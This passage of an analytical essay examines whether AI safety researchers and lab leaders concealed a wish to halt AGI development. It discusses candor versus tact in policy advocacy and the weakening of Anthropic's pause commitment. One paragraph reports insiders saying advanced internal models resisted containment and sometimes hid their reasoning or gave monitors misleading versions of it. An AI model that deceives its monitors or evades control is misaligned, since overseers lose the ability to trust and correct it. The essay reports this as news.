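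Other comments suggest that the wish to stop was common. Seth Herd said that most serious AI safety people he heard from thought humanity should shut down AI development but couldn't, and that trying and failing might make extinction more likely. He said they therefore didn't know what to advocate in public, a position he considered consistent and honest. Another commenter, simeon_c, said that playing down the danger was very common among the many people in AI policy and safety he had talked to. He recalled one of the most senior people in the field calling the March 2023 open letter stupid just before its release, because it would make later policy work harder. These are personal impressions, and the two men may have been talking to different people.

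### What company leaders said by 2026

Leahy and Alfour base their charge against the unnamed heads of AGI companies on private conversations, so outsiders can compare it only with the leaders' public statements. Amodei had been open about the risk. Hubinger noted in 2023 that Amodei had already publicly estimated the chance of doom.

In January 2026, Amodei was still distancing himself from people who wanted to stop AI development. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. One critic on LessWrong objected that a person can reasonably think an AI takeover very likely, and that Amodei seemed to dismiss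 this view along with the sensationalism. Another commenter was about 80% sure that Amodei considered pausing and cooperation bad ideas, but doubted that he dismissed them so completely in private. That doubt repeats the 2023 accusation, which was also a guess about what someone privately thought.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would not go public that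 year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct.

None of them called for AGI progress to stop. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects that had not slowed down pull ahead. His proposal is narrower than Christiano's ideal pause, which would be global and include hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He concluded that people must ask how to build AI as well as whether to.

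The rivals' quick agreement fits Leahy and Alfour's suspicion that leaders had kept quiet for fear of falling behind in the race, since each could speak more safely once the others had. It fits Amodei's explanation equally well, because they had all just watched the same rapid progress. Even if the leaders were sincere in 2026, we can infer little from that about what they privately believed in 2023.

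Some critics also doubted that the call for a slowdown was sincere. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call was a bid to capture regulators or an election stunt. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and argued that the industry should not be trusted to police itself. Huamani and Chan wrote in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated effort.

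### What employees said

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September, just before Amodei's essay, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also warned that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, ABC11 reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

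Others had left AI labs with similar warnings, but this time important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). One of them was Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of Alignment Science, according to Hopkins's newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). A few days later Hubinger shared Amodei's essay and wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. This was a public criticism of the industry's actual pace, whereas in 2023 he had volunteered what he would do with a magic button.

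Many of his colleagues were still speaking only in private. On 24 November Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They told her the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

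An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had been clear that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

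This is the 2026 evidence closest to what Leahy and Alfour described, since it comes from people inside the leading companies who want training to stop but tell a reporter so only anonymously. It is unclear how many want training to stop, because a person can oppose releasing a model and still want to train the next one. These people were also reacting to models that did not exist in 2023, so their fears are not evidence of what anyone was hiding then.

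## Whether candor costs influence

Leahy and Alfour's claim that silence makes candor riskier for others depends on how outsiders decide which views are extreme. Most politicians can't assess the arguments about AGI themselves, so they look at how many experts hold a view and how respectable those experts are. Whenever someone loses credibility by asking for a stop, everyone else has another reason to keep quiet.

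This silence can continue even if everyone in the field privately agrees. It would end if their agreement became common knowledge, because nobody looks like a crank for holding a view that everyone knows is widespread.

### The six-step plan

Leahy and Alfour sketch how the field could get there:

1. Christiano's Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy issue a press release saying that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that otherwise there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies.
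2. Safety staff at the AGI labs repeat this publicly.
3. Lab leaders who agree say so too.
4. The people who have spoken start coordinating openly against organisations, and groups within organisations, that keep racing.
5. They agree on a plan whose stated goal is a world in which humanity's whole existence is not at risk.
6. They pursue it publicly and relentlessly, without compromising on their beliefs.

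The order makes sense if, as they say, people with less status defer to those with more. Social scientists call it preference falsification when people hide what they want because of social pressure. In one common model of how it breaks down, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will.

In an invented example, ten researchers privately favour a stop. Two will say so whatever anyone else does. Two more will speak once three others have, and the remaining six are waiting for four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first two speak, so outsiders conclude that most of the field opposes stopping. But if one of the two waiting for three others speaks early, that makes three speakers, and the other joins. Four speakers are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken.

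But the chain breaks easily. If the researcher waiting for four others doesn't favour a stop, the chain ends at four speakers, because the next person needs five. So the plan depends on what people really believe. It might have failed at the first step, since Christiano thought a company could defensibly continue under some conditions and might have refused to put his organisation's name on the press release.

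The 2023 statement on extinction risk appeared with many prominent names already on it, so none of the signatories had to be the first to speak out. It was also easy to sign because it contained no request to stop anything.

The model also leaves out opponents and the press. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* points out that different audiences have different windows, and that statements reach them through intermediaries, distorted by the media and contested by organised opponents. Anyone who claims to know how their words will move a window is predicting a very complicated system. This is a good argument against shading the truth for strategic reasons, but it counts equally against Leahy and Alfour's confidence in coordinated honesty.

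### The case for tact

People who play the inside game argue that their credibility is limited and that they should use it to push for something they can get. Habryka and Olivia Jimenez discussed this in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* soon after the post appeared. Jimenez had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and had once made very similar complaints, but she grew more sympathetic to people working with government after she moved to Washington.

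She had heard second-hand of at least one congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up extinction. Other staffers told her that the subject would be poorly received, though they cited no specific evidence. Her own difficulty was that explaining an AI takeover took a long time, and connecting it to the policy she was recommending took several more steps. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to terrorists, bioweapons and hacking.

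Tact also helps hold coalitions together. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argued that a rule triggered by tests of dangerous capabilities need not alienate people who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, because if the doubters are right, no model will ever trigger it. He also thought early wins would make later ones easier, because politicians gain influence by getting things done. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky feared that advocates would win only a partial pause, and that it might end because people felt the advocates had "cried wolf".

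These are good reasons to ask for something modest, but weaker reasons not to say what one would ideally want. Even Hubinger, who objected to purity tests, said he definitely agreed with a commenter that RSPs would be more appealing if their backers also said a moratorium would be great.

Jimenez's problem is harder, because one sentence about extinction could ruin the rest of the meeting. A reader of the dialogue suggested the "onion test", which says that you needn't emphasise your strangest beliefs, but someone who later learned everything you think should not be surprised. Jimenez could pass this test while talking mostly about bioweapons, as long as she mentioned that something else worried her more.

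### Using people's candor against them

According to someone who took part in Control AI's campaign against RSPs, Andrea Miotti ran it while also working at Conjecture, and his colleagues there had almost no influence over it. The banner on the group's X account showed Amodei's photograph and credited him with saying there was a one in four chance of human extinction. He had actually put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%.

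Hubinger objected that using Amodei's words against RSPs would discourage the heads of other labs from speaking clearly about the risk and make them less likely to adopt good RSPs. This objection uses Leahy and Alfour's own argument about the downsides of honesty against their allies.

The commenter aysja answered that the public has no duty to give lab heads incentives to tell the truth. In aysja's view, lab heads should say how much risk they are imposing on everyone, whatever the consequences, and people upset by the answer should push back. Ben Pace agreed that the matter was too important for lab heads to be strategically evasive. Hubinger replied with a motto from his time at Google, "hope is not a strategy". He thought the main purpose of outside pressure was to change companies' incentives. Another commenter pointed out that holding leaders to a standard of honesty also puts pressure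 on them.

Aysja is right about what lab heads owe the public. Hubinger's objection still matters to the strategic claim, because that claim is a forecast of what people will do. Campaigners could avoid much of the problem by quoting people accurately and criticising evasive leaders at least as hard as frank ones.

### What happens when concealment comes out

Habryka sympathised with people who found extinction hard to explain, but had much less patience with those who asked others to hide their connections. Several effective altruists in Washington had told him that people recruited friends into important policy jobs, asked them to play down how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked openly. Jimenez had met a milder version outside Washington, where a few people in AI governance told her they would understate their friendship if anyone asked. They wanted her to do the same,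 so being honest would have made her seem disloyal.

Habryka thought trust lost this way would be extremely hard to rebuild. He feared that officials would notice a close-knit group with a shared ideology and a lot of power, and would turn against all of it because they couldn't tell who belonged. The public also had good reason to ask about these connections after the collapse of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist.

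Politico had already published articles about the influence of effective altruists in Washington, and Jimenez thought the exposure had so far blocked very little of their work. This small test suggests that they had overestimated the harm of being open, as she suspected, but also that being found out was less disastrous than Habryka feared. One reader doubted that there was much trust to lose, since people in politics rarely assume that their opponents act in good faith.

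Jimenez also worried about tact. Policy people often said that AI had immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but nobody who heard it would guess that the speaker thought everyone might die. She suspected that officials who mentioned catastrophic risk in press releases did not take a 10% chance of doom seriously, and so would not consider the drastic measures it might require.

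Both Habryka and Jimenez doubted Conjecture's own candor. Habryka said Alfour had earlier tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, because they would interfere with Conjecture's own inside game. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture, but still took the episode as evidence that the company did whatever seemed tactically useful at the time. If Habryka is right, Leahy and Alfour had themselves used the strategy they later called cowardly.

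### What moved the Overton window

Habryka said that for about five years, people in AI governance had been the loudest in urging others not to talk publicly about extinction, for fear of looking like clowns. Then some people stopped listening, and the two open letters and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* followed. Habryka thought these had moved policy, and that people could have spoken up at least a year earlier. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all shown interest in the subject in 2015.

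He admitted that it might all have depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Jimenez was not convinced that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Several readers also thought the new models had made people more willing to speak out.

The same disagreement came up again in 2025, when Nate Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. They went no further than saying that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought the process could start within three years. By being cautious, the guests had missed a chance to discuss their real worry with someone who already shared it.

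Soares's other main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they were only distantly connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. But few famous people replied to their cold emails, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

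This shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt message. It's weak evidence about legislation, because praising a book doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. They may have been waiting for one another, like the researchers in the illustration.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the Overton window in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and he credited blunt advocates with much of the shift since then. AI was improving while these advocates were speaking out, so neither man's impressions can show how much each contributed. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving similar legislators either a blunt or a tactful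 version of the same briefing and comparing what they did afterwards.

They also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and give the bill stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that an even weaker bill might have survived. But Soares noticed that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as if AI were an ordinary industry in a race with China. He thought the bill's modest demands had encouraged this, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

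Shlegeris replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares then recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, Soares, a leading advocate of candor, expected it to have short-term drawbacks, as Leahy and Alfour did.

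How people state a belief matters as well as whether they state it. In the comments under *A case for courage*, Shlegeris advised saying plainly that AI might cause doom while showing that you know the listener may not find this obvious, so that they don't wonder whether you think they're an idiot. Another reader warned against arguing that people should care about even a tiny chance of disaster because so much is at stake. Many people, the reader said, have learned to ignore arguments of that form. Soares agreed that this argument does damage, especially when the speaker privately thinks the chance is substantial.

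One participant gave a principled reason for not simply demanding a stop. He put the risk nearer 25% than 90%, and thought a coalition to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who had confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that people with this view often leave outsiders thinking they want AI development to continue, when they would stop it if they could do so well. The first participant conceded that he had sometimes done this, and said he was trying to state more consistently that he wished people just wouldn't build AI.

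### What became of the conditional pause

The pragmatists' forecast can also be compared with what happened. In 2023 Hubinger outlined a path to success in which labs would adopt RSPs, governments would turn them into hard regulation, and labs would have to stop scaling whenever they could not show that a dangerous model was safe.

Much of the first part happened. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic says its policy also pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, part of the stronger safeguards it activated in May 2025.

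Anthropic says the principles behind such policies helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, go further and call the companies' frameworks a foundation for these rules. The pragmatists can claim some credit, but the rules Anthropic describes require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which is much less than requiring them to stop.

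The commitment to pause fared worst. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Control AI had told the public that companies could opt out if they thought a competitor might beat them, which was misleading in 2023. But in the second version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

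Anthropic's main justification was that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less responsible rivals. Collman had predicted almost exactly this in 2023, when he asked why a lab would ever let an RSP stop it. Anthropic also found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. This resembles Hubinger's complaint about Control AI, since in both cases a company would be worse off for being frank about risk.

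Karnofsky, who had written in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. He said on a podcast that RSPs had never meant a promise to pause regardless of what everyone else did. A reader later quoted this under Hubinger's essay and contrasted it with version 1.0, which said that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in Anthropic's. Williams and Freund note that the exceptions had always made the commitment conditional, but that many people thought it was binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people have since lost trust in the company, and Habryka had warned of a similar loss of trust from other kinds of concealment.

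Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gave Anthropic some credit for honesty, arguing that openly dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Williams and Freund also came to prefer an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps the new structure of industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

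Critics of RSPs were therefore right to doubt that a voluntary policy would make a company stop. But campaigners who openly demanded a pause did not get one either, so the failure of the pragmatists' plan doesn't show that bluntness would have worked better. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in federal politics. Williams and Freund replied that if the real obstacle was that no company could realistically stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind them all. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown that September.
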